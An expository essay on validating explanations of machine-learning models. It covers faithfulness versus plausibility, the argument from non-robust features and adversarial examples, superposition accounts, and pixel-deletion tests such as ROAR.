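# Validating human-meaningful explanations when a model's features disagree with human perception

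## What makes an explanation meaningful, faithful and validated

Explainable AI is the branch of machine-learning research that tries to explain to people why a model produced a particular output. Most of these models are neural networks, which are long compositions of numerical functions whose parameters are learned in training rather than set by a programmer. Anyone with access to a network can read its parameters, but they are not recognizable as reasons. People therefore explain the output in their own terms, for example by saying that the model called a picture a cat because it detected ears. Such an explanation is easy to give but may be wrong, because the network may have relied on something that people cannot see or would not think to mention. Checking the explanation is harder than it first appears, and several terms must be defined before anyone can try.

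The usual test bed is the image classifier, a model that takes in a picture and returns a label such as "cat" or "car". During training, an algorithm adjusts the network's settings until its outputs match the labels on a set of pictures as often as possible, but it doesn't specify how the network should arrive at those labels. *Trustworthy Machine Learning*, a textbook by Mucsányi, Kirchhof and colleagues (2023), gives the example of a car classifier. If most of the cars in the training set are on highways, the highway predicts the label well, and ordinary training does not stop the network from using it in place of the car.

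Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, define a feature as any function that assigns a number to an input. How furry a picture is counts as a feature, and so does a weighted sum of every seventh pixel. Their simplified classifier, for two classes that they write as +1 and −1, has the form

C(x) = sign( b + Σ w_f · f(x) )

where x is the picture, the sum runs over the features f that the classifier has learned, w_f is the weight on each, and b is a constant. A deep network computes its features through many layers, but its last step has roughly this shape. Since training selects features only for how well they predict the label, Ilyas and colleagues point out that ears or a tail are no more natural to a classifier than anything else that predicts equally well.

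A feature exists as a function whether or not a given model computes it. Here, a model *uses* a feature when changing that feature while holding the rest fixed changes the model's output on the inputs in question.

### The forms an explanation can take

An attribution map marks the parts of an input that supposedly mattered most to the output. The oldest kind for neural networks, the saliency map, uses gradients, which Mucsányi and colleagues explain with an example. Suppose one pixel has the red, green and blue values (232, 216, 231) and the classifier gives "cat" a score of 96.5%. If raising the red value by one, with nothing else changed, lowers the score to 96.4%, then the change in the score divided by the change in the red value approximates the gradient, the rate at which the score responds to that value. Backpropagation computes the gradients for all pixels in one forward and one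 backward pass, whereas changing pixels one at a time would take a separate run of the network for each. The saliency map shows these gradients as brightness.

Heatmaps often look persuasive. *Towards falsifiable interpretability research* (Leavitt and Morcos, 2020) describes the typical case, in which a heatmap highlights a cat's ears and the viewer concludes that the ears mattered most. Much of that conclusion comes from the viewer. The map records how the score responds to tiny, separate changes to single pixels, not how it would change if the ears were removed. It also marks a location without identifying what mattered there, since the same pixels contain an ear, some fur, a sharp outline and possibly a pattern nobody can see.

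When the input is text, an explanation can attribute the model's output to individual words. In *Explaining Deep Neural Networks*, Camburu (2020) describes a hypothetical model that gives "The movie was very good" four stars, and an explanation that attributes three of them to "good" and one to "very". Other explanations use concepts, which are human categories such as "striped", and quantify how much each concept contributed to the output.

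Some researchers instead study single units, the small components of a network whose activity feeds into the next layer. They collect the images that activate a unit most strongly, or have a computer generate one, and name the unit after what they see. Leavitt and Morcos repeat a warning from the researcher Ferenc Huszár that a unit may respond to random noise, like television static, while the generated "optimal" image for it may be a plain grey square, which resembles none of the images that activate the unit in practice.

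Finally, an explanation can be a written sentence. Camburu collected about 570,000 human-written explanations for a task in which a model decides whether one sentence follows from another. If the first sentence describes a woman walking her dog in the park and the second describes a person in the park, the explanation is that a woman is a person and that walking in the park implies being there. She then trained models to produce similar explanations for their own outputs.

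These forms differ considerably in how much they leave to the reader, but they share an aim. A *human-meaningful* explanation accounts for the output in categories that people recognise and can apply themselves. "It has ears" qualifies because anyone can sort photographs by it.

### Faithful and plausible

Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, distinguish two qualities of an explanation that earlier work often conflated. Plausibility is how convincing the explanation is to people. Faithfulness is how accurately it reflects how the model reached its output or, in the terms above, the extent to which it names what the model uses.

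An explanation can easily be plausible but unfaithful. Jacovi and Goldberg give the example of a separate text generator, trained on human-written explanations, that produces an explanation for each of a model's outputs. It learns to write what a person would write, but nothing ties its explanations to what the model computed. Language models that explain their own outputs raise a similar worry. *Faithfulness vs. Plausibility* (2024) suggests that training on human preferences between answers may make these self-explanations less faithful.

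Attribution maps have failed in the same way in experiments. Leavitt and Morcos describe a 2018 study in which Adebayo and colleagues replaced a network's trained settings with random ones and drew the maps again. For many methods the maps hardly changed, although the network had lost everything it learned in training. In many cases the maps also closely resembled the output of an edge detector, a simple filter that traces outlines without a trained network. People notice outlines too, so a map that follows the outline of a cat will look right to them whatever the model is doing.

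Explanations that are faithful but not plausible get less attention. At the extreme, as Camburu notes, one could explain any output by writing out the full chain of functions that produced it. This explanation would be perfectly faithful but useless. In *Why is "Problems" Predictive of Positive Sentiment?*, Qu, Arguello and Wang (2024) trained models to tell good product reviews from bad ones. Each model has one weight per word, so its weights can be read directly. The word "problems" counted towards a *good* review. This accurately describes the model, but most people would think it was a mistake until they remembered phrases like "no more problems" and "without any problems".

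The "problems" case also shows that an explanation can be meaningful without being plausible. Anyone can check whether a review contains the word, so the explanation is fully meaningful, but it isn't what people expected.

Camburu points out that an explanation can give a correct argument for the label and still misdescribe the model. For example, pointed ears are a decent reason to call an animal a cat, but knowing a lot about cats does not help determine whether the model relied on the ears.

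### What "uses" leaves open

Some of these difficulties remain even when we know exactly how a model works. Camburu invents a review scorer that checks for three phrases in order. It returns 0.9 if the text contains "very good", otherwise 0.7 if it contains "nice", otherwise 0.6 if it contains "good", and otherwise 0. Given "The movie was good, it was actually nice", the scorer returns 0.7.

Deleting "good" leaves the score at 0.7, while deleting "nice" lowers it to 0.6. By the definition above, the scorer therefore used "nice" on this sentence but not "good". Shapley values, which come from game theory, give a different but also reasonable answer. They average what a word adds to the score over all the orders in which the words could be added. "Nice" adds 0.7 if it comes before "good" and 0.1 if it comes after, for an average of 0.4. "Good" adds 0.6 if it comes first and nothing if it comes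 second, for an average of 0.3. By this measure "good" matters nearly as much as "nice", because it would have kept the score at 0.6 if "nice" had been missing.

Both answers describe the scorer accurately, but they answer different questions. Any test of faithfulness depends on what researchers choose to vary and what they hold fixed, so two tests based on different choices can disagree even if neither is flawed. Partly for this reason, *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), which combines a doctoral-style survey with experiments, still treats faithfulness as an open validation problem. Researchers assess it through proxies that rest on different assumptions, and the results vary between tasks and models. Jacovi and Goldberg had already argued for treating faithfulness as a matter of degree. An explanation simplifies, so it will be wrong somewhere,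 and a single counterexample is not much use as a refutation.

### Why agreement does not validate

Validation here means a test that an explanation could fail if the model did not use what the explanation names. Checking whether the explanation fits the model's behavior on ordinary pictures is not enough, as a small example shows.

Suppose a classifier sorts pictures into cats and everything else. The presence or absence of visible cat ears matches the true label on 90% of images, and a faint pattern that people cannot see matches it on 95%. Within each class, errors from the two cues are independent. The classifier uses only the pattern. Someone who does not know this proposes the explanation "it looks for ears" and tests it by comparing the classifier's answers with those a pure ear-detector would give on the same pictures.

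| Ears match the label | Pattern matches the label | Share of images | Model agrees with an ear-detector |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | 0.90 × 0.95 = 85.5% | Yes |
| Yes | No | 0.90 × 0.05 = 4.5% | No |
| No | Yes | 0.10 × 0.95 = 9.5% | No |
| No | No | 0.10 × 0.05 = 0.5% | Yes |

The explanation fits 86% of images, but removing the ears from every picture while leaving the pattern intact would not change any of the model's outputs.

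The 86% agreement depends on how well the ears predict the label. Under the same assumptions, any visible feature that matches the label on a share *a* of images would agree with the model on a share 0.95a + 0.05(1 − a), or 0.05 + 0.9a. The only property of the feature in this formula is how well it predicts the label, so that is what the check measures. A feature that was right on 98% of images would agree with the model on 93.2% of them, even though the model would use it no more than it uses the ears.

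More data of the same kind would not help, since a million pictures would only make the estimate of 86% more precise. The problem can be worse if the failures are not independent. If the pattern fails only on pictures where the ears also fail, agreement rises to 95%.

Agreement of 86% does rule out a model that uses only ears, since that model would agree with the ear-detector every time. But nobody expects a short explanation to fit perfectly, and a person who finds that it fails on one picture in seven will probably blame bad lighting or a hat. The figure cannot distinguish a model that relies mostly on ears from one that ignores them. The evidence for that is in the 14% of images where the ears and the pattern suggest different labels, and someone who has never heard of the pattern cannot select images for that conflict.

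Sometimes even that 14% is missing. In *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation*, Lee, Liu and colleagues (2026) consider a translation model that must choose a gender for the Spanish word for "doctor", and a single unit inside it that pushes the choice towards the masculine. In their toy training data, every doctor is male and every male is a doctor, so the data can't show whether the unit responds to doctors or to men. The difference matters because a unit that responds to doctors would mean that the model infers gender from profession. Only sentences from outside the training data, about female doctors or men who are not doctors, could settle the question.

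Lee and colleagues call a claim falsifiable when a targeted test or intervention could in principle prove it wrong. Six years earlier, Leavitt and Morcos had also asked for falsifiable claims, and complained that too much of the field relied on pictures that *felt* explanatory. Their complaint still applies. *LLMs Explain't* (2026) reports that two methods for finding meaning in language models looked sound under the standard tools, and that their premises broke down only when the experimenters added diagnostic controls. To test a claim about the ears, the natural intervention is to remove them and see how the output changes, though it is hard to remove part of a picture cleanly.

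People's opinions of an explanation measure its plausibility, so they cannot replace a test of its faithfulness. Jacovi and Goldberg argue that people cannot judge faithfulness, because if they understood the model that well, they would not need the explanation.

### Three ways a model can depart from human perception

The ears example involves a feature that people cannot see. A model can also disagree with human perception in milder ways, which call for different checks. In terms of the classifier's formula, a person and a model may weight shared features differently, differ over whether a visible feature deserves any weight, or differ over a feature that the person cannot compute.

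Differences in the weight given to each feature are the easiest to miss. A person might identify an animal mainly by its outline and a little by its coat, while a network does the reverse. Camburu retells a sharper case, in which models predicted which pneumonia patients were likely to die. In the training data, patients with a history of asthma died less often because hospitals treated them faster, on account of their higher risk. A doctor and a model trained on such records could both take asthma into account, but with opposite signs. An explanation that merely listed asthma among the important factors would be faithful but incomplete, and the doctor would wrongly conclude that the model treated asthma as raising the risk of death.

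Other features are easy to see but seem irrelevant. In reviews of car parts and accessories, Qu and colleagues found that the word "fit" predicts a negative review. To most readers the word looks neutral or slightly positive, but buyers tend to use it when a part did *not* fit. They expect parts to fit, so they don't mention it when one does. The researchers trained a separate model on 200,000 reviews for each of five product categories and looked for features that held up on new reviews, so the association is not an accident of a small sample.

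For the main part of their study, Qu and colleagues kept only words whose omission significantly worsened a model's performance, so the models did use them. They then asked people which outcome such words indicated. Participants relying only on intuition were right 50% of the time, no better than chance. Because the researchers had chosen the words for being unintuitive, this result doesn't show how common such words are. It does mean that a reviewer who rejected explanations for sounding wrong would reject some that are true.

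There is a reason behind "fit" that a person can understand once it is explained, and they can then find the word themselves. The faint pattern in the cat pictures has no such reason, and people can't see it. Ilyas and colleagues found that standard image datasets contain features like this, which are highly predictive but imperceptible to people. They call these features non-robust because a tiny, deliberate change to the picture can reverse their link to the label. An explanation that faithfully named such a feature would have to use terms that no one could apply by looking at the picture.

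## The argument that explanations cannot be both meaningful and faithful

Ilyas and colleagues drew a general conclusion about explanations from features that people cannot see. Their evidence comes from adversarial examples, which are ordinary pictures altered too slightly for people to notice but enough to make a classifier give the wrong label. They proposed that these errors occur because the classifier has learned something true about the pictures, which the small change reverses. Many researchers had previously regarded the errors as aberrations caused by too few training pictures or the odd geometry of high-dimensional spaces.

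### Useful, robust and non-robust features

The definitions cover two classes, with the label y equal to +1 or −1. Every feature f is shifted and scaled so that it has an average of zero and a variance of one over the data. A feature is *ρ-useful*, for some ρ above zero, if

E[ y · f(x) ] ≥ ρ

where E is the average over pictures x and their labels. A useful feature therefore tends to be positive for one class and negative for the other.

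A feature is *γ-robustly useful*, for some γ above zero, if it still predicts the label after an adversary has done the worst possible to each picture:

E[ min y · f(x + δ) ] ≥ γ

The minimum is over all changes δ in Δ(x), the set of changes the adversary may make to x, usually all those up to some size ε. A *useful, non-robust* feature has a ρ clearly above zero but fails this second condition even for γ = 0. It points to the right class on ordinary pictures, but after the worst allowed change it points, on average, to the wrong one.

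The difference is easy to calculate for a linear feature. Suppose f measures how far a picture lies along some direction, divided by s, the standard deviation of the pictures along that direction. A change of length ε can then lower y · f(x) by at most ε/s, which leaves ρ − ε/s. Let ε be 0.5. A feature with ρ = 0.6 and s = 5, along which pictures vary a lot, keeps 0.6 − 0.1 = 0.5 and is robust. A feature with ρ = 0.9 and s = 0.2 ends up at 0.9 − 2.5 = −1.6. Ordinary training would favour the second feature because it predicts better, but pictures vary so little along it that a tiny change is larger than the typical difference between them.

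### Training on pictures that look mislabelled

Ilyas and colleagues tested whether real datasets contain useful non-robust features by building training sets in which almost nothing else could help a classifier.

1. Train a standard classifier C on the original pictures.
2. For each picture x, choose a target class t.
3. Among all pictures within a small distance ε of x, search for the one that C most confidently assigns to t. Formally, this means minimising the loss L_C(x′, t) over pictures x′ with ‖x′ − x‖ ≤ ε.
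4. Store the result with the label t, and drop the original label.
5. Train a new classifier from scratch on these pairs alone, and test it on the original, unmodified test pictures with their true labels.

To a person, the new training set looks mislabeled, with dogs labeled "cat" and ships labeled "frog". The researchers chose the target labels in two ways, either at random for each picture or by a fixed rule that relabels every picture of one class as the same other class.

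| Training set | CIFAR-10 | Restricted ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| Original pictures and labels | 95.3% | 96.6% |
| Perturbed pictures, random target labels | 63.3% | 87.9% |
| Perturbed pictures, fixed target labels | 43.7% | 64.4% |

Random guessing would give 10% accuracy on CIFAR-10, which has ten classes of small pictures, and about 11% on Restricted ImageNet, which has nine broad animal classes.

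The scores with fixed targets are lower but provide stronger evidence. If the rule labels cats as "dog", a classifier that learned from visible cat ears would call real cats dogs and score close to zero on the test pictures. The 43.7% score must therefore have come from the perturbations.

According to *Discussion and Author Responses* (Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues, 2019), if adversarial examples were only accidents, the original classifier would have put a large weight on some feature with no real connection to the classes. The perturbations would have exploited that weight, and a new classifier would have learned the same useless feature and failed on ordinary pictures.

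A further experiment suggests that different networks pick up similar hidden features. The researchers used a ResNet-50 network to make a fixed-target training set, then trained five other network designs on that set. Adversarial examples made for the ResNet-50 more often fooled the designs that learned more from the set.

### From hidden features to unfaithful explanations

Set out as premises, the reasoning runs like this:

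1. Standard image classifiers use non-robust features.
2. People cannot understand these features.
3. A faithful explanation must name the features that the model uses.
4. A human-meaningful explanation can name only what people recognise and can apply.

If all four premises are true, no explanation of a standard image classifier can be both faithful and human-meaningful. The last premise only restates the definition of "human-meaningful", so any dispute must be about the other three.

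Ilyas and colleagues say their conclusion holds only as long as models rely on non-robust features. They infer that the search for explanations that are both meaningful and faithful "cannot be pursued independently from the training of the models themselves". They also criticise methods that make explanations look better by building in assumptions about what an explanation should look like, because they argue that these methods hide predictive features that the model uses. A heatmap cleaned up in this way may please viewers because it omits part of what the model used.

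### Do classifiers really use non-robust features?

A perturbation towards "cat" might add a visible feature too faintly for a person to notice but strongly enough for a classifier to learn from. Some of the new classifier's accuracy would then come from robust features. Goh (2019), in *Robust Feature Leakage*, estimated how much. He took the ten features of a robust linear classifier for CIFAR-10, whose robustness he could verify analytically, and trained a linear classifier on the relabelled pictures using only those features.

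With random targets, the model reached 23.5% accuracy on the ordinary test pictures. Goh presents this as at least 23.5 points of an 88% accuracy, and calls the lower bound weak because a nonlinear model might extract more. The 88% looks like a mistake, since it matches the figure for restricted ImageNet. Goh tested on CIFAR-10, where Ilyas and colleagues had reported 63.3%. The leak is 37% of the accuracy if measured against that figure, rather than 27%, though guessing alone would give 10 points.

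The same test gave 6.81% with fixed targets, worse than guessing. Goh found no leakage with these targets and considered it plausible that non-robust features drive most of that accuracy.

The authors replied that they had designed the fixed targets partly for this reason. In their example, a visible feature f(x) is +1 for cats and −1 for dogs, and the perturbation can move it by at most 0.1. If the new labels y are random, the average of y · f(x) starts at zero. Pushing every picture towards its new label raises the average to 0.1, so the visible feature slightly predicts the label. If the rule instead swaps cats and dogs, a cat's feature falls from +1 to 0.9 but its label is −1. The average is then −0.9, so the feature still strongly predicts the opposite of the new label.

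In another comment, Goh noted that the sum of a useful robust feature and a useless non-robust one can meet the formal definition of a useful, non-robust feature, although everything predictive about it is visible. Engstrom and colleagues accept that their definition allows this. But they argue that in the fixed-target set, the perturbation would flip only the useless part, so the new classifier would attach the visible part to the wrong class and do badly on ordinary pictures. It did not do badly. They also accept that some adversarial examples are mere bugs, as Preetum Nakkiran showed by constructing some, so their claim covers only some adversarial examples.

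In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2023) disputed the description of non-robust features as "useful". They used a second pair of training sets devised by Ilyas and colleagues. Each image in these sets starts as an unrelated picture and is adjusted until a chosen classifier's internal representation of it nearly matches that of the original picture. The adjusted image carries mainly robust features if the classifier is robust. With a standard classifier, it carries mainly non-robust features and tends to look to people like the unrelated picture.

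Li and colleagues trained networks on these sets using supervised learning, which relies on labels, and three methods that do not. Contrastive learning teaches a network to match altered copies of the same picture, masked image modelling teaches it to fill in missing patches, and diffusion teaches it to remove noise. For each method, the researchers fitted a linear classifier to what the network had learned and divided its accuracy by the accuracy obtained from ordinary pictures. Their overall score is the lowest of the four ratios. On CIFAR-10, it was 0.791 for the robust features and 0.307 for the non-robust ones. The original evaluation, which used only supervised learning, had given them similar scores of 0.854 and 0.823.

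Li and colleagues conclude that non-robust features are shortcuts tied to one way of learning. This limits what the 2019 experiments show about pictures in general, but it does little to weaken the argument against explanations, because a faithful explanation of a supervised classifier that uses these shortcuts has to include them. Li and colleagues also extracted non-robust features from the networks trained without labels, and these transferred poorly as well. Other ways of learning therefore seem to have non-robust features of their own.

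Their other result is harder to reconcile with the 2019 framework. Ilyas and colleagues had reported that ordinary training on the robust set yields a robust classifier. But under a stronger attack that could change each pixel value by up to 4/255 of its range, such a classifier was only 12.37% accurate. Features apparently don't divide into robust and non-robust sets as cleanly as those names suggest.

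Even so, the fixed-target experiment is strong evidence that supervised classifiers respond to non-robust features and that some of these features predict the true label. But none of these experiments directly measured how much a classifier relies on non-robust features for ordinary pictures.

### Can people understand them?

The abstract of the 2019 paper calls non-robust features "brittle and (thus) incomprehensible to humans". The step from brittle to incomprehensible needs an argument, because the definition refers only to the set of allowed changes, not to what people can see. A thin, clearly visible detail would count as non-robust if the adversary were allowed to make changes large enough to erase it. Robustness also does not guarantee that people would recognise a feature. In *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization*, Reznik, Sipper and colleagues (2026)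 tested images designed to make pairs of robust classifiers disagree, and found that each classifier in the pair predicted people's choices about as well as a coin toss.

Springer, Mitchell and Kenyon (2021), in *Adversarial Perturbations Are Not So Weird*, suggested that many non-robust features respond to small parts of things people recognise, such as a dog's nose or a cat's whiskers, rather than to unrelated artefacts of the dataset. To test this, the researchers trained a classifier on a fixed-target set, in which the visible features pointed to the wrong classes. They then tested it on pictures rebuilt from a robust classifier's internal representation. Only robust features should carry information about the class in these pictures.

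If the non-robust features were separate artefacts, they would not help the classifier with these pictures, and the misleading visible features would push its score below chance. Instead, it scored between 11.1% and 14.3% on CIFAR-10, where chance is 10%, and between 21.8% and 24.4% on a nine-class version of ImageNet, where chance is 11.1%. Springer and colleagues treat these scores as a lower bound. The scores are slightly above chance on CIFAR-10 and about twice chance on ImageNet, so at least some hidden features accompany visible ones.

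This brings such features closer to human terms but doesn't quite make them meaningful. If a classifier responds to a tiny pattern inside the whiskers, the explanation "it saw whiskers" identifies the right location but not the property the classifier used. The mistake would also be hard to catch, because erasing the whiskers erases the pattern too, so the output changes just as it would if the explanation were correct.

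*Adversarial Examples that Fool both Computer Vision and Time-Limited Humans* (2018) instead tests whether adversarial perturbations affect people, and reports that they do when people see a picture only briefly. When participants had to choose between two wrong classes, they tended to choose the one that the perturbation targeted. A general loss of picture quality could explain more errors, but not this bias towards the targeted class.

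Veerabadran, Goldman and colleagues (2023), in *Subtle adversarial image manipulations influence both human and machine perception*, removed the time limit. In three experiments, each with almost 400 participants, people saw two nearly identical versions of one picture and chose which looked more like, for example, a cat. The versions differed only in their perturbations, which changed pixel values by 2 to 16 on a scale from 0 to 255, so participants could not choose based on the picture's obvious content. In one experiment, the comparison version carried the mirror image of the same perturbation, to control for the amount of change.

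People chose, more often than chance, the version that the networks favoured, and this bias increased as the perturbations grew. Its 95% confidence interval ran from 3 to 5 percentage points in one experiment and from 5 to 7 in the other two. The effects are consistent, but a perturbation that shifts people's choices by a few points can reverse a network's answer.

Other studies used adversarial images that look obviously odd, including synthetic shapes and pictures resembling television static. In *Humans can decipher adversarial images*, people could reliably predict the labels a machine would give these images. *What do adversarial images tell us about human vision?* attributes much of the agreement to educated guesses from superficial cues such as colour, combined with a short list of possible answers. When the experimenters controlled for these and other details of the design, agreement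 fell to near chance. *Investigating Human-Identifiable Features Hidden in Adversarial Perturbations* (2023) makes the stronger claim that perturbations from several kinds of attack naturally contain patterns people can identify.

There is no agreed measure of what would count as a human counterpart to a network's adversarial example. Adversarial examples are usually found using gradients, which, as *Are Deep Neural Networks Adequate Behavioural Models of Human Visual Perception?* (2023) points out, can't be obtained from human perception. Human perception also varies from one viewing to the next. Allowing larger changes to the image doesn't solve the problem, since a large enough change turns a picture of a banana into a picture of a crocodile.

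The experiments show that non-robust features affect human vision, but not that people can use those features as reasons, which an explanation requires. A participant who picks the "more cat-like" version 55% of the time has no category to name or to apply to the next picture.

### Superposition and the origin of adversarial examples

Two papers from 2025 trace adversarial examples to how networks store information. If their account is right, some of the hidden features may be made of familiar ones.

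A layer with n units has room for only n directions at right angles to one another. Networks often need to represent more features than that, so they store them along directions that overlap. Researchers call this superposition. If a_i is how strongly feature i is present and v_i is its direction, what the network reads off for feature j is

a_j + Σ a_i (v_j · v_i)

where the sum runs over all the other features. The sum is interference. On ordinary inputs few features are present at once, so it stays small. An adversary can arrange for many to be present at once. If 100 unrelated features each have a strength of 0.1 and an overlap of 0.1 with "ears", together they add 100 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 1 to the reading for ears, as much as an actual pair of ears at full strength.

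Gorton and Lewis (2025), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, tested the idea in small artificial networks that had to represent 100 features with 20 units. They increased or reduced superposition by changing how often the features occurred, and vulnerability to attack mostly rose and fell with it. Training the networks to resist attacks also reduced superposition. They could not change superposition directly in ResNet18, an image classifier. They could show only that robust versions had less of it by an indirect measure, and that a strongly attacked image activated 2.8 times as many internal features as a clean one in the last layer they examined.

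Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition*, used the overlaps between features to predict which perturbation would be most effective. In their artificial task, the perturbations that a standard attack found pointed in nearly the same direction as the predicted ones (cosine similarity of 0.92 to 0.97, where 1 means the same direction). When the network had enough room to keep all classes at right angles, 1,000 attempts produced no successful adversarial example.

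The results for image classifiers are less clear. Stevinson and colleagues narrowed the last stage of a CIFAR-10 classifier to force its ten classes to overlap. They then measured how well the overlaps predicted an attack's effect on classes other than the original and the target. With two dimensions, the correlation was 0.89, but the classifier was right on only 58.7% of pictures. With ten dimensions, the correlation fell to 0.16 and accuracy rose to 89.3%. In a network without the narrow stage, the correlation rose again when strong regularisation, a penalty on large weights, compressed the network. The researchers claim that superposition is sufficient for adversarial vulnerability, not that it is necessary, and offer it as a complement to earlier explanations.

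Gorton and Lewis also reinterpret the relabelled training sets. They suggest that classifiers can learn from these pictures because a perturbation mixes components that interfere with each other but are individually useful. They did not test this by retraining a classifier on such pictures. They also have to answer the reply to Goh's composite features. If the interference has no predictive value of its own, a classifier trained on fixed targets should have learned the wrong classes.

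If the superposition account is nonetheless right for some classifiers, the difficulty in explaining them would be that they use too many features for anyone to follow, rather than features nobody can recognise. On an ordinary picture, where interference is small, "it has ears" might be close to a faithful explanation. On an attacked picture, a faithful explanation would list hundreds of weak, unrelated activations. Each might be recognisable, but together they wouldn't form anything a person would call a reason. This assumes that the stored features correspond to human concepts, which both papers largely take for granted.

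### Can a faithful explanation leave them out?

If faithfulness is a matter of degree, as Jacovi and Goldberg propose, an explanation that covers only what people can see may still be partly faithful. Whether that is good enough depends on which inputs and which aspect of the output the explanation is meant to cover.

A simple classifier might use two features, visible ears and a pattern people can't see. In ordinary pictures, each feature is +1 if it indicates a cat and −1 otherwise. The classifier gives the ears a weight of 2 and the pattern a weight of 1, and labels a picture "cat" when the total is positive. A picture with ears scores 3 with the cat pattern and 1 with the opposite pattern, while a picture without ears always scores below zero. The ears therefore decide the label of every ordinary picture, and "it has ears" is a completely faithful explanation of the "cat" label. It is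 an incomplete explanation of the score, because the pattern can change the score by two points. If an adversary pushes the pattern to −3, a picture with ears scores −1 and is labeled "not a cat", so the explanation no longer matches the label.

The pattern in this example can predict the true label, and an attack on it succeeds. The 2019 experiments demonstrated these two properties, but a pattern can have both and still never decide an ordinary label. If the weights were reversed, the pattern would decide every label and the ears would decide none. Whether a faithful explanation must name the non-robust features therefore depends on the particular classifier's weights, so the premise that it always must is too strong.

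Springer and colleagues' results give some idea of how much real networks rely on robust and brittle features. Their standard CIFAR-10 classifier was right on 94.1% of ordinary test pictures and 69.2% of pictures rebuilt to preserve the features of a moderately robust classifier. It can evidently classify many pictures correctly using robust features alone. But the 25-point drop does not cleanly measure how much it relies on brittle features, because the rebuilt pictures look unusual and still carry brittle traces of the unrelated pictures they started from.

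One could also describe the hidden part coarsely, by saying that some of the score came from patterns too fine for people to see. Anyone can understand this description, and it may well be true. But nobody could use it to sort pictures, so it doesn't meet the standard for human-meaningful explanations and only shows that one is missing.

How much this matters depends on why someone wants the explanation. A person who suspects that a car classifier relies on highways needs to know about a visible feature, and may not care what else contributes. A person worried about sabotage cares mainly about the hidden features. Both can use a partial explanation if it comes with an estimate of what it leaves out, which the cleaned-up heatmaps lack. As the cat-ear example showed, checking that an explanation agrees with the model's ordinary answers cannot produce that estimate. It requires changing the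 visible features while holding the hidden ones fixed, doing the reverse, and comparing the effects on the output.

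## Testing which features a model uses

It is hard to change the visible features of a photograph without disturbing the hidden ones, so researchers mostly rely on cruder tests. They delete pixels, randomize the network's weights, or train it on data designed so that they know which features it should use. These tests don't use people's opinions of an explanation, so being persuasive doesn't improve its score.

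### Deleting the important pixels

A computer can delete pixels in the order of importance that an attribution map gives them and watch the output. The usual removal test goes like this:

1. Run the model on a picture and record the score for the label it chose.
2. Rank the pixels by the importance that the map assigns to them.
3. Replace the highest-ranked few per cent with a neutral value, such as the average colour.
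4. Run the model again, and repeat with a larger share of the pixels.

If the map is right, deleting the most important pixels first should make the score fall quickly. Some researchers also delete the *least* important pixels first, which should barely change the score.

The test can refute a map. If the top-ranked pixels are removed and the output stays the same, the model did not use them on that picture, in the sense defined earlier. A fall in the score is harder to interpret, because a photograph full of grey holes is unlike the training images, and the model may fail on it for that reason alone.

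In *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks*, Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2018) measured how large this effect can be. Their ResNet-50 network correctly labelled 76.68% of the test pictures in ImageNet, a large collection of photographs. When they replaced a random 90% of the pixels in each picture, the network's accuracy fell to 0.5%. A map made of random numbers would therefore have appeared to find pixels the network needed.

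Even a clean result would only concern a location, because deleting a cat's whiskers also deletes any faint pattern inside them.

### Retraining after the deletion

Hooker and colleagues proposed to make the damage familiar. Their procedure, ROAR (short for "remove and retrain"), has the following steps:

1. Use an attribution method to rank the pixels of every picture, in both the training set and the test set.
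2. Replace the top-ranked share of each picture with the average colour.
3. Train a new network of the same design, from scratch, on the damaged training pictures.
4. Measure its accuracy on the damaged test pictures.

Deleting the pixels that a good attribution method ranks highest should leave the new network with little useful information. The researchers tested 18 methods on three datasets, deleting between 10% and 90% of the pixels, and trained five networks for each combination. As controls, they deleted pixels at random or with a Sobel filter, which finds edges without using the network.

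Networks retrained on images with 90% of their pixels deleted at random still reached 63.53% accuracy on ImageNet. Accuracy without retraining had fallen to 0.5%, so most of that drop came from the images being unfamiliar to the network, not from lost information.

The accuracies below are for networks retrained with 90% of the pixels deleted. Lower figures are better for the attribution method.

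| How the deleted pixels were chosen | ImageNet | Food 101 | Birdsnap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing deleted | 76.68% | 84.54% | 66.65% |
| At random | 63.53% | 68.37% | 38.12% |
| Sobel edge filter | 65.94% | 69.58% | 44.33% |
| Gradients | 66.75% | 78.36% | 56.08% |
| Integrated Gradients | 68.20% | 80.87% | 60.30% |
| Guided Backprop | 70.38% | 75.69% | 59.76% |
| SmoothGrad-Squared | 11.09% | 8.34% | 12.40% |
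| VarGrad | 10.41% | 15.69% | 9.23% |

Integrated Gradients adds up the gradients along a path from a black image to the picture, and Guided Backprop discards negative signals as it works backwards through the network. Both did worse than random deletion here, as did plain gradients, except that Guided Backprop did very slightly better than random when only 10% of the pixels were deleted. SmoothGrad-Squared and VarGrad did far better than random. They compute maps for 15 noisy copies of the picture, then take the average square or the variance of those maps, respectively. The table shows the versions built on plain gradients.

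One objection is that the retrained network differs from the one being explained. Hooker and colleagues acknowledge this, but argue that if accuracy drops, the deleted pixels were very likely informative to the original network too. If accuracy does not drop, either the pixels were uninformative or other pixels carried the same information.

I think the objection is more serious than that reply allows.

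In the cat example, visible ears match the label on 90% of pictures and a hidden pattern matches it on 95%. If the classifier this time uses only the ears, a true explanation marks the ears. When they are deleted, a new network trained on the altered pictures can learn the pattern and score 95%. A false explanation marks the pattern, and deleting that leaves the new network with the ears and a score of 90%. ROAR would rate the false explanation higher because it measures the information about the label in the pictures, not what the original classifier used.

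The same problem affects the artificial data that Hooker and colleagues used to check their method, ROAR. Each example had 16 numbers, and only four carried information about the label. They ranked the numbers in the worst possible order, with the 12 uninformative ones at the top. Accuracy fell quickly as they deleted those 12 without retraining the model, but when they retrained it, accuracy held steady until they reached the informative four. They took this as evidence that ROAR evaluates rankings correctly.

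But their formula also adds a shared random disturbance to all 16 numbers. The least-squares model they used puts some weight on the 12 uninformative numbers to estimate the disturbance and subtract it. Deleting them hurts the model because it uses them. The retrained model can manage without them because the other four numbers are enough to cancel the disturbance. The simpler test therefore gave a more accurate picture of what the original model used, although ROAR correctly located the information.

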